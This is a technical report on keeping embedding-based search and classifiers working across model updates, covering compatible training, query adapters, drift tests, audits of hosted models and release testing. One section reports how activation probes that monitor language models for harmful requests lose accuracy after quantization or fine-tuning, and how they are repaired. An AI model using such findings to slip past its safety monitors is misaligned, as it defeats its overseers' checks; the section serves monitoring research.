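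When bge-base replaced MiniLM on a million passages, this method came within 0.0023 of the new model's Recall@10 after re-embedding 26.4% of the collection. On the full 8.8 million passages, it re-embedded only 3.75%, but its Recall@10 was 0.009 below the new model's. The method also slows search, since embedding 50 documents took 31–187 milliseconds on one GPU. It only postpones re-embedding the remaining documents, because the company can't retire the old index until every document has a new vector.

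### Testing for compatibility

A compatibility test runs the same labelled queries in three ways:

| Queries embedded by | Documents embedded by | What Recall@k measures |
|---|---|---|
| Old encoder | Old encoder | the present system |
| New encoder | Old encoder | the upgrade before re-embedding |
| New encoder | New encoder | the upgrade after re-embedding |

Shen and colleagues call a new model backward-compatible if the second result is better than the first. They also define the update gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that the company gets without re-embedding:

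update gain = (R(new, old) − R(old, old)) / (R(new*, new*) − R(old, old))

R(a, b) is the accuracy or recall when model a encodes the queries and model b encodes the stored items, and new* is the best new model trained without regard to compatibility. An update gain of 1 means that re-embedding the stored items would not improve results. If R(new, old) is below R(old, old), shoppers would be better off with the old system.

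If the company plans to replace vectors gradually, the team should repeat the test with different shares of the index re-embedded and report recall separately for listings with old and new vectors.

A version record stored with every vector can prevent accidental mixing. It needs more than the model's name, because the same model can produce different vectors under different settings. Zhao and colleagues fixed five things for each encoder:

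- the exact revision of the model
- the prompt, or instruction text added to the input
- the pooling method, which combines the vectors of individual tokens into one
- the side on which the software pads short inputs
- the handling of the marker that ends a text

Search software can then block comparisons between vectors whose records are incompatible. Some encoders are designed to use different prompts for queries and documents, so the compatibility rule should list permitted pairs of records instead of requiring identical ones.

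If the team has no record of how the old vectors were made, it can re-embed a sample of the stored documents with the encoder that supposedly produced the vectors. The cosine between the stored and recomputed vectors should be almost exactly 1. A lower value means the encoder, its settings or the text has changed.

### Training the new encoder to work with old vectors

Backward-compatible training, which Shen and colleagues introduced, makes new queries usable with old vectors. Their face models learn by classifying pictures of known people, and the classifier has one weight vector per person. An old embedding of a person's face tends to point in the same direction as that person's weight vector. When training the new encoder, they keep the old classifier fixed and add a second term to the loss:

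total loss = loss with the new classifier + λ × loss with the old classifier

Both terms use the new encoder's embeddings. To reduce the second term, the encoder has to place each face where the old classifier recognises it, and therefore near the old embeddings of the same person. The number λ sets how much compatibility counts. The old classifier has no weight vector for people who were not in its training data, but the average of their old embeddings can serve as one.

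In the main experiment, the old model was trained on half the people in a collection of 1.7 million celebrity photographs, and the new models were trained on the full collection. The table shows the share of faces identified in a search, at a threshold that allowed 1% false identifications.

| New model's training | New queries, old stored images | New queries, new stored images |
|---|---|---|
| No compatibility term | 0.0% | 76.88% |
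| Penalty on the distance to old vectors | 0.50% | not reported |
| Old classifier, old training data only | 67.23% | 73.86% |
| Old classifier, all training data | 70.70% | 74.40% |

The last method beat the old system's 59.34% without re-embedding anything, with an update gain of 65%. But it lowered the new model's own accuracy by 2.5 points, a loss that remains even if the company later re-embeds every image. On the pedestrian task, the loss was only 0.2 points.

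Compatibility can also weaken over several releases. Shen and colleagues trained a second model to be compatible with the first, and a third to be compatible with the second. When used to search the first model's stored images, the second model identified 39.0% of faces and the third only 36.1%, although the third was trained on twice as much data as the second. Both still did better than the first model, which identified 22.6%.

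Some changes to the model made the method fail. When the old and new models used different types of classification loss, accuracy across versions was 45.5%, below the old model's 54.2%. When the new encoder could output only non-negative numbers, accuracy across versions was 17.7%, below the old model's 59.3%.

Later research has tried to reduce the loss of quality. *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (2023) argues that compatible models lose some ability to tell items apart because they have to fit imperfect old vectors. It proposes re-embedding the collection in the background while the system stays in use. According to *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026), some newer methods don't need the old model as a reference during training.

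Making a new model compatible with old embeddings doesn't have to worsen its own search results. *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025) adds a map that is close to a rotation to an already trained image model. In one test, the new model's search score with its own vectors rose from 71.78 to 75.44. Some of this gain may come from adapting the models to the test task, so it doesn't show that compatibility itself does no harm to search results.

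Backward-compatible training also requires control over the new encoder's training. A company that uses an encoder from an outside provider can only work with the vectors it receives.

### Drift-Adapter and the old model as the bar

An adapter of this kind leaves the new encoder unchanged and translates its query vectors into the old space. To train Drift-Adapter, Vejendla embeds a sample of 20,000 stored documents with the new encoder and pairs each result with the document's old vector. The adapter g minimises the average of

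‖g(new vector) − old vector‖²

Vejendla tested three forms of g. The simplest is the rotation from Procrustes alignment. The second, a low-rank affine map, can also stretch the space and add a constant vector. The third is a small neural network that adds a nonlinear correction. Each added less than 10 microseconds to a search.

The results below are for indexes of a million items. They give Recall@10 as a percentage of what the new encoder would achieve after full re-embedding.

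| Upgrade | No adapter | Rotation | Affine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM to MPNet, three text collections | 59–72% | 95–97% | 97–98% | 98–99% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14, images | 64% | 94% | 96% | 98% |
| GloVe word vectors to MPNet, news | 21% | 59% | 63% | 72% |

Vejendla estimates that an adapter reduces the computation for an upgrade by a factor of more than 100, but the paper's figures for re-embedding a million items are inconsistent. One table lists about 100 GPU-hours, and another lists 0.5–1. With the second table's figures, which include one to two minutes for training the adapter, the saving would be a factor of 15 to 60.

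Zhao and colleagues object that recall relative to the new model is the wrong standard. The company could simply keep the old encoder for queries while it re-embeds the documents, so an adapter is useful only if it beats the old system. For the upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base, the old system already achieves 94.7% of the new one's recall:

| Queries and documents | Recall@10 | Share of the new model's recall |
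|---|---|---|
| Old queries, old documents | 0.8335 | 94.7% |
| New queries through a rotation, old documents | 0.4119 | 46.8% |
| New queries through the best of five adapter families, old documents | about 0.56 | 64% |
| New queries, new documents | 0.8805 | 100% |

Across the twelve real upgrades, an adapter would need 91.9–99.2% of the new model's recall to match the old system. This percentage is highest when the new model is only slightly better than the old one. In one comparison of two models for searching program code, a rotation adapter reached 98.0% of the new model's recall, which is within Drift-Adapter's reported range. But the old model reached 99.9%, so search was worse with the adapter than with the old system.

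Adapters beat the old model in only one of 15 model pairs, an upgrade from the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding to the 8-billion-parameter version. They raised Recall@10 by at most 0.0044, which is about a tenth of what full re-embedding would add and less than the 0.005 that Zhao and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest difference that matters.

### Why the two studies disagree

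The studies define a correct result differently. For Vejendla, the correct results are the ten nearest neighbours that the new encoder finds after full re-embedding, so the new encoder scores 100% by definition. Zhao and colleagues count passages that people judged relevant to the query. Vejendla's measure shows how closely the adapter reproduces the new encoder's results, but not whether those results are good. Vejendla also gives no score for old queries on the old index.

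The two studies also used different queries. Vejendla used held-out documents from the same collections as the stored items, so the adapter handled the kind of text it had been trained on. Zhao and colleagues used search queries in their main tests. This difference cannot explain the whole gap, because Zhao and colleagues also trained adapters on query pairs, and the 64% is their best result from any training set.

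The choice of models also matters. Vejendla's two text encoders both come from the SentenceTransformers library and may be unusually alike. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a rotation achieved between 6% and 98% of the new model's recall. The 6% was for the upgrade from MiniLM to e5-base. An affine map reached 64% for the same upgrade, so much of the mismatch there was not a rotation.

Drift-Adapter's high score is still hard to explain. Yang, Liu and Zhao (2026) point out in *VIBRA* that an adapter that perfectly reproduces the old query vectors also reproduces the old model's search results, including its mistakes. By Vejendla's definition, its score would be the overlap between the old and new encoders' top ten results. For MiniLM and bge-base, Zhao and colleagues found that even the old index's first 50 results missed 21.5% of the new encoder's top ten. A perfect adapter for that pair could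 therefore score at most 78.5%.

Reaching 99% would require either that MiniLM and MPNet find almost all the same nearest neighbours in Vejendla's collections, or that the adapter's errors move queries towards the new encoder's results. Caspari and colleagues found that even very similar encoders shared only about eight or nine of their top ten results.

Vejendla's scores without an adapter are also surprisingly high, at 59–72%. Two encoders with unrelated coordinates should agree on almost nothing in a million items, as with Shen and colleagues' face models. Something about the encoders or the set-up made the task much easier than usual, and Vejendla does not explain what. The 95–99% scores with an adapter are therefore a poor guide to how well other encoders would do.

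Neither study scored the same adapter by both definitions, so it remains unknown how much each difference contributes. A team can settle the practical question for its own upgrade by measuring old queries on the old index.

An adapter can beat the old model if it is trained to retrieve relevant results rather than to imitate the old model. Yang and colleagues fine-tune the new encoder on pairs of images and captions so that its queries find the right items among the old vectors. During training, they also combine its queries with those of the old encoder and a third encoder that makes different mistakes. Across five upgrades and five collections, the share of queries whose first result was correct rose by an average of 6.5 percentage points over the old model, and by up to 18. This method requires paired training data and access to the encoder's weights, which a simple adapter doesn't need.

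Zhao and colleagues' standard also depends on the old encoder still running. If a provider has withdrawn it, the company cannot embed queries the old way, and an adapter may be the best available stopgap. The company can still train one if it has kept the listings' text, despite Vejendla's warning that this requires the old model. It can embed a sample of the listings with the new encoder and pair each new vector with the old one already in the index.

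### Classifiers and probes left on their old weights

A classifier with old weights has the same problem as an old index, because its weight vector is defined in the old coordinates. The most direct recent evidence comes from studies of probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations (the vectors it computes while processing a text) as input. Companies use probes to detect harmful requests, among other things. In most of these studies, the new model is the old one trained further, so the damage should be smaller than after retraining from scratch.

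Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied the probes unchanged to updated versions of the models. Some updates quantized the model, which stores its numbers at lower precision. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small additional weight matrices, or with QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model. The table reports AUROC, which measures how well a probe separates positive examples from negative ones.

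| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The effect depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% of those for harmful requests and 8% of those for requests that a model should refuse.

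The study covers 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and random subsample, but they are far from independent. The fine-tuning results come from only eight separately fine-tuned models, four for each original, so Duan's confidence intervals of a few percentage points are too narrow. The contrast with quantization is large enough to be convincing, but the failure rates could be quite different with other fine-tuning data.

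AUROC can also understate the practical loss. For the harmful-request probes, it fell by a median of only 0.024 across all updates. But at a threshold allowing 1% false alarms, the share of harmful requests the probes caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, a chat model and a model fine-tuned on reasoning texts from a stronger model. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC on the main test set, XSTest, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

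Moving an embedding at right angles to a linear probe's weights doesn't change the probe's score. Even if a 30-degree turn had its full effect, under simple assumptions the probe would keep cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the two classes. The probes on the reasoning models kept 88–98%.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Duan's most stable probes were for requests that a model should refuse, and they also used XSTest. Tsatsos tested only this kind of probe, so the good result may not extend to probes for personal information.

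A probe's decisions can change even when its AUROC stays the same, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. On a second test set, Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts when reading the base models, and 38–68% when reading the reasoning models with the probes' weights and threshold unchanged. A company that checked only AUROC could miss such a rise in false alarms.

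Real updates have been much less destructive than the simulated drift in Sahoo and colleagues' experiment, where AUROC fell to about 0.50, but they can still remove information as well as move it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that, during a language model's reinforcement learning on programming tasks, an unchanged probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792. Refitting therefore recovered only about half of the loss.

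In Duan's experiments, retraining the probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the new activations still contained most of the information. Duan also repaired probes without new labels by running the same texts through both versions and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This is the same idea as Drift-Adapter, but it suits a classifier better than a search index. The repair only has to restore the classifier's old decisions, and reproducing the old vectors perfectly would do that.

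The map repaired all 111 probes that needed it, though Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained as little as half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. The averages are more reassuring, since the personal-information probes returned to an average AUROC of 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid the old coordinates by describing each input by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed example texts. Rotating the whole space leaves these angles the same, so a probe trained on them can work on another model. These probes degraded less than ordinary ones after model updates. When moved to a different language model, they kept on average at least 85% of their AUROC above chance, but some failed even though a probe trained on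 the new model could still detect the property.

None of these studies tested a frozen classifier on two released versions of a text encoder. They give reason to expect trouble with the marketplace's prohibited-goods classifier after fine-tuning, but not enough evidence to estimate how many listings it would misclassify.

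## How is a silent change noticed in a live or externally hosted model?

The comparisons so far assume that the team knows about the new encoder and can run it beside the old one. If the marketplace rents its encoder from an outside provider, the team may not be able to do either. The provider can update the model, compress it or change how it prepares text under the same model name. Sometimes the provider doesn't notice a problem either. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded answers from its Claude models. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

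### Why live embeddings can't show what changed

Monitoring tools often compare the embeddings of recent inputs with those from an earlier baseline period. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, describe a method that ran on a commercial monitoring platform for 18 months:

1. Divide the baseline embeddings into clusters, each with a central point.
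2. Record the share of baseline embeddings in each cluster.
3. Assign every new embedding to the nearest of the same central points and record the shares again.
4. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of shares, which is zero if they are identical.

Gupta and colleagues interpret a rise in the divergence as input drift. But, as with the outlier monitor described earlier, a new encoder with a different orientation can also raise the divergence, even if sellers post the same goods as before.

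The size of the measured drift also depends on the encoder. Gupta and colleagues applied their method to the same shifted text collections using six text representations. Word2vec was consistently poor at detecting the shift, while three newer encoders did well.

Changing the encoder can also leave the distribution of vectors unchanged. If the vectors lie evenly around a circle, rotating them all leaves the circle evenly covered, but a classifier that keeps its old weights will fail. The monitor does not detect this because it does not track which listing received which vector.

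A change in live search results is just as ambiguous, because it can come from new documents as well as from a new encoder. In an experiment in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, adding about 1,980 documents to an index of 7,920 displaced roughly a fifth of the top 50 results, even though the encoder had not changed.

### Two tests for a change in distribution

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) tests whether two samples of embeddings come from the same distribution. It uses a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two vectors are. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2h²), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The width h sets how quickly it falls.

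1. Take a sample of old embeddings and a sample of new ones.
2. Average the kernel over all pairs of old embeddings, all pairs of new ones, and all pairs with one of each.
3. Calculate MMD² = (old–old average) + (new–new average) − 2 × (old–new average).
4. Pool the embeddings, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculate. Repeat this, say, 999 times.
5. If b of the random splits give a value at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (b + 1)/1,000.

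If the average similarity between vectors is 0.30 within the first sample, 0.32 within the second and 0.29 across the two, MMD² is 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.29 = 0.04. Two samples from the same distribution would give a value near zero, because vectors would be as similar across the samples as within them.

The other standard test trains a classifier to tell old embeddings from new:

1. Label the baseline embeddings "old" and the recent ones "new", with equal numbers of each.
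2. Train a classifier on half of them.
3. Measure its accuracy on the other half.
4. Compare the result with 50%, the accuracy of guessing. With n test embeddings, the standard error of a guesser's accuracy is 0.5/√n.

An advantage of this test is that the team can look at the listings the classifier most easily identifies as new, which may reveal what changed.

Both tests can flag harmless shifts when samples are large. Suppose Christmas decorations rise from 3% to 5% of listings and nothing else changes. The best possible classifier calls every decoration "new" and everything else "old", which makes it right 51% of the time. Whether the test detects this depends on the sample size:

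| Test embeddings | Standard error | Standard errors between 50% and 51% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.16 points | 6.3 |

The shift is the same size in every row, but a marketplace with 100,000 test embeddings would get an extremely small p-value. MMD behaves the same way. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) explain in *Model Equality Testing* that some kernels can detect any difference between two distributions, given enough samples. Operators of a busy service should therefore compare the size of the effect, such as the classifier's accuracy, with its values from ordinary weeks.

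### Sending the same texts again

The team can distinguish a change in the encoder from a change in its inputs by embedding its reference set, storing the vectors, and embedding the same texts again every hour or day. Any difference between the new and stored vectors beyond numerical error must come from the model or from the way software processes the text.

The raw cosine between the stored and new vectors is the right measure here, because even a pure rotation would disrupt the existing index and classifiers and should trigger an alert.

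The fixed texts should cover the main kinds of listing and query, as well as cases that processing might treat differently, such as very long texts and unusual spacing. In *Why `OpenAI Embedding` return different vectors for the same text input?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user added a space to the end of "hello" and got a cosine of only 0.912 between the two embeddings. If someone changed how the software trims spaces, the embeddings of listings with stray spaces could change substantially, but a reference set without such spaces would not reveal it.

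The requests should pass through the same software as live traffic but bypass any cache, which would return the stored vectors. If the team also saves the exact request sent to the provider, it can tell whose software changed. When identical requests produce different vectors, the cause is on the provider's side.

### How much do hosted embeddings vary?

A hosted encoder can return slightly different vectors for the same text even when nobody has changed the encoder. The published measurements of this come mostly from users and cover only a few texts.

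In the same forum thread, a user embedded "hello" 50 times with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, and five of the calls returned a vector that differed from the usual one. Another user made 50 calls and found an average cosine of 0.9999997 between the results, a seemingly negligible difference. However, a third user reported documents moving in and out of a similarity threshold.

*Embedding Model Determinism, big difference*, another thread on the forum, concerns the newer text-embedding-3-small. The user who started it repeatedly embedded the title "War Stories On The Path To Least Privilege", and about a quarter of the pairs of calls had a cosine of only 0.968, an angle of 14.5 degrees. A reply generated with a language model attributed this to not dividing by the vectors' lengths, but the user did so and got the same result. Another user embedded a query and a paragraph 100 times, and their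 similarity stayed between 0.824468 and 0.824574.

The vector a text receives may also depend on the other items in the request. *the same text but return the different vectors*, a question on the embedding provider Voyage AI's forum, reports that "hello" received one vector when sent alone and another when sent with a second text.

Experiments on models that researchers run themselves show how an unchanged model can give different outputs. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers and then varied only how they ran them. Repeating a call under identical conditions reproduced the output exactly, but changing the batch size (the number of texts processed together) altered the rounding. With 32-bit numbers, this never changed a predicted label. With bf16, a 16-bit format, it moved as much as 56.7 percentage points of predicted probability from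 one class to another.

Padding had a larger effect on labels. Padding adds filler tokens so that all the texts in a batch have the same length. In the classifiers based on GPT-2, the filler came before the text and shifted every real token's position number, so the model received a different input. Changing the padded length changed the label in about one in five comparisons for these models, but never for those based on BERT, where the filler came after the text. Numbering only the real tokens removed the effect. Kasa and colleagues measured classifiers, but an encoder that numbers its tokens in the same way would have the same problem.

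### Setting a tolerance

A tolerance has to allow for this variation without hiding a real change. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, solve a similar problem for language models by collecting results from every acceptable combination of hardware and software, then flagging only results outside that range. The marketplace can't choose the provider's hardware, but it can sample the variation over time:

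1. Embed each reference text about 30 times over several days, alone and in batches of different sizes.
2. Store every clearly different vector that the service returns for a text.
3. At each check, calculate the cosine between the new vector and the closest stored one.
4. Set the limit somewhat below the lowest value seen in normal operation.
5. If a text falls below the limit, send it several more times, and raise an alarm if the difference persists.

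Storing several vectors per text handles cases like the "War Stories" title. If the service returns one of two vectors at random and a quarter of pairs of calls differ, the rarer vector appears in about one call in seven. Thirty calls would miss it less than 1% of the time.

For most of the texts in the two OpenAI threads, a limit of 0.9999 would leave plenty of room for numerical error. The repeated calls matter because even rare false alarms add up. Checking 200 texts every hour produces 1.75 million comparisons a year, so a one-in-100,000 chance of a false alarm on each comparison would cause about 18 false alarms a year.

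The number of texts whose embeddings change is a clue to the cause. A replaced encoder should change nearly all the embeddings, whereas a new length limit would change only those of long texts. An alarm that goes off only when most embeddings change would therefore miss the new length limit.

Small changes are harder to detect when a wide range of conditions counts as acceptable. In one test by Karvonen and colleagues, harmless differences between two types of GPU partly hid a small change in a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words.

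An alarm shows that something changed, but not whether the change matters. If a listing's old and new vectors have a cosine of 0.9999, they are 0.8 degrees apart, so the angle between any two such listings could change by at most 1.6 degrees. That could reorder a page of nearly identical hoses without making the results worse, or push a prohibited listing across a classifier's threshold. To find out, the team has to run its reference queries and classifiers on the new vectors and count the changed results. A passing check doesn't rule out changes to kinds of text missing from the reference set.

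### Testing a hosted language model

Language models can also change while their names stay the same. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. This is a risk for search monitoring too, because some systems use a hosted language model to judge results. The system described in *MOSS* (2026) therefore saves the judge's scores from every run and compares new runs with earlier ones. Having the judge score a fixed set of results each time would show whether the judge or the search results had changed.

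The tests below compare distributions of answers, because a language model's output is usually partly random and single answers can differ even when the model hasn't changed. Rounding can change an answer even when the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, is zero. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different answers.

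**Model equality testing.** Gao and colleagues apply MMD to text. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from the hosted service and from a trusted reference, which can be a published copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. The kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The test needs only the text of the answers.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against compressed models and models that put a hidden watermark in their text. Its power was much lower against 16-bit versions. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the published versions. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

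**The rank-based uniformity test.** Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one hosted answer per prompt, but the tester must have a genuine copy of the model:

1. Send each of 100 prompts to the service once, and generate 100 answers to each with the local copy.
2. Score every answer by how unusual its tokens are according to the local copy. The score is the average logarithm of each token's rank in the model's list of likely next tokens.
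3. Find where the hosted answer's score falls among the 100 local ones.
4. Test whether these positions are spread evenly across the 100 prompts, as they would be if the two models were the same.

Zhu and colleagues assumed that a dishonest provider might send only some requests to a cheaper model, so they averaged each test's power (its chance of detecting the substitution) over all shares of diverted requests from 0% to 100%. A test that detected nothing would score about 0.05, its false-alarm rate. Their test scored 0.39–0.64 for models compressed to 4 bits per number, compared with 0.21–0.63 for MMD with the same number of calls. It detected little or nothing for 8-bit versions, scoring 0.05–0.13.

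One audit by Zhu and colleagues also shows that a text comparison can flag a trivial difference. MMD rejected a hosted Mistral model in every trial, while the rank test rejected it in only 19%. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. When they restored the space, MMD's rejection rate fell to 21%.

**Border-input tracking.** Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts at which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token of the answer. If the raw scores of two tokens differ by δ and the temperature is T, the model chooses the higher-scoring one with probability

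1 / (1 + exp(−δ/T))

In an exact tie, δ is 0 and each token appears half the time. If a small change to the model raises δ to 0.01, the favoured token's probability is 50.2% at T = 1, which is almost impossible to distinguish from a tie. At T = 0.001 it is 99.995%, so the other token almost never appears. A prompt with a clear favourite would not reveal the change at this temperature, because the same token would win before and after it.

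To find border inputs, the tester sends many short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those whose first token varies. The tester then samples these prompts 50 times to record their normal behaviour. In each later check, the tester sends five prompts three times each and reads only the first token.

On deliberately altered models, the method reached an AUROC of 0.90, and hourly checks would cost an estimated $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best version of model equality testing that Chauvin and colleagues tried reached 0.88 but would cost $67 a year. Border inputs could detect even a single step of fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 0.87.

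Monitoring 53 commercial services with border inputs for 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of these, in which the provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter one. The method doesn't work everywhere, since only 78% of 131 services had usable border inputs.

| Test | What the tester needs | Hosted calls per check | Measured detection |
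|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | text of the answers; trusted or earlier answers | about 250 | 77.4% median power |
| Rank-based uniformity test | text of the answers; a local copy of the model | 100 | average power of 0.39–0.64 (4-bit) and 0.05–0.13 (8-bit) |
| Border-input tracking | first token at temperature zero; earlier answers | 15 | AUROC of 0.90 |

The figures in the last column measure different things on different models, so they can't be used to rank the tests. The rank test is unavailable for a closed model because only the provider has the weights. Border inputs are the cheapest option for frequent checks, while model equality testing can use the company's own prompts and compare whole answers.

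A detected difference may not affect quality. On a programming test, the MMD between two services explained only 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that two services behave the same. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used model equality testing on services that resell access to well-known models, warns that the test covers only the prompts sampled.

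### GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known report of a hosted model changing is *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to find out what had changed. OpenAI offered the versions separately, so the researchers knew which one they were testing.

The most widely reported result came from asking GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* gives the original figures, a fall in accuracy from 97.6% to 2.4% on 500 numbers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". They tested 500 composite numbers and concluded that GPT-4 had mostly switched from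 guessing "prime" to guessing "composite".

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test. The table shows GPT-4's original and revised results, along with results for two other tasks. A happy number is one that eventually reaches 1 if you keep replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits.

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes (original version) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
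| 500 primes and 500 composites (revised version) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting happy numbers, plain question | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Counting happy numbers, asked to reason step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Code that passed its tests exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
| Code that passed after removal of the text around it | 52% | 70% |

The revised June score is close to the 50% that GPT-4 would get by always answering "composite". The paper reports that GPT-4 gave that answer for 99.7% of the numbers, but the two figures in its breakdown, 49.9% and 48.8%, add up to 98.7%.

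Guessing is a less likely explanation for the March score. If GPT-4 still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right to score 84.0% overall. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the March version called almost all composites prime, but they tested only composites with no factor below 30. The March version could probably recognise easy composites, such as even numbers, but not hard ones. The fall from 84.0% to 51.1% was therefore a real loss for anyone asking that question in that way, but it was much smaller than the original figures suggested.

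Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). The happy-number results fit this distinction, because the main change was in how the model responded to the instruction to reason step by step. That instruction raised the March version's score by 56.6 points but the June version's by only 3.2, although the June version did slightly better on the plain question. These results don't prove that the June version could still have scored 83.6%, because it didn't reach that score with either prompt.

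The code results are clearer. The June version often wrapped its programs in formatting marks that made them fail when run directly. With those marks removed, it solved more problems than the earlier version did.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the change was random. Between March and June, GPT-3.5's answers changed on 27% of the questions in an opinion survey. Running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so chance alone cannot explain the difference.

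To claim that a model has lost an ability, a tester needs questions with a balanced mix of correct answers, more than one way of asking them, and a score that separates content from format. To check whether an application still works, the tester should use the application's own prompts and leave the output unedited. A program that ran GPT-4's code as written would have failed on 90% of these problems in June, even though the model had become better at solving them.

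## How is a new version tested before release, and what can be done if it fails?

Suppose the marketplace has trained a new encoder and must decide whether to release it. The table lists the seven steps of a release test. Quick checks come first, because a fault in how the software prepares text would make every later result meaningless. Steps involving live users come last.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
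|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check preprocessing and version records | wrong prompts or settings, faulty test code | changes caused by training | engineers' time |
| 2. Compare embeddings on the reference set | failed training, groups of items that moved | whether the movement matters | embedding the set with both versions |
| 3. Run each downstream system as it will run in production | broken frozen classifiers, misplaced thresholds | systems that nobody listed | retraining and re-embedding |
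| 4. Count flips overall and by subgroup | regressions concentrated in one group | uses missing from the test data | labels for items on which the versions disagree |
| 5. Compare with same-recipe reruns | more change than retraining usually causes | whether the usual amount is acceptable | extra training runs |
| 6. Run on live traffic without showing the results | recent and unusual inputs, problems under load | users' reactions | running two systems at once |
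| 7. Release gradually, with a way back | large effects on users | small, slow or rare harms | regressions for some users |

### Testing before live traffic

*The ML Test Score* by Breck, Cai and colleagues (2017) lists 28 tests for machine-learning systems, based on experience at Google. One checks that the code that prepares inputs for training gives exactly the same values as the code that runs in production. Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and found that this was one of the least common tests, although mismatches between the two had caused problems for many teams. The marketplace can run the same listings through its test software and its live service to check that the embeddings match.

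The test software needs a version record too. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe a fault in their own test code for V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, that averaged filler zeros into the scores. Correcting it raised accuracy only from 48.3% to 48.5% but changed the results of 11 of the 506 tests. Eight of those switched from right under all four test settings to wrong under all four, or the reverse.

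A deliberate change to the scoring altered 214 results and raised accuracy by 2.6 points, even though the model's weights never changed. Accuracy counted only tests with a clear verdict, and it rose because the number of those tests fell from 470 to 442 while the number the model got right fell only from 228 to 226. These are two cases on one model, found after the fact, so they don't show how common the problem is. But they are a good reason to rerun the old encoder with the current test code instead of relying on its stored scores.

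The embedding comparison in step 2 can stop a release early. If neighbour overlap is close to what shuffled listings would give, training has probably failed. A good score isn't enough to approve a release, because no similarity measure reliably predicts which decisions will change.

In step 3, the team tests the combination it will deploy, including any classifier that keeps its old weights and any partly re-embedded index.

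Thresholds need particular attention. In *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?*, Dadok (2018) describes how Sift, which sells fraud scores from 0 to 100, checks each new model. Its customers block or review transactions above thresholds that they choose themselves. A new model can rank fraud better and still disrupt a customer by changing how many transactions exceed the threshold. If p is the share above it, Sift calculates

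relative change = (new p − old p) / old p

Increasing the share of transactions sent for review from 20% to 21% gives reviewers 5% more work, but increasing it from 0.5% to 1.5% triples their work.

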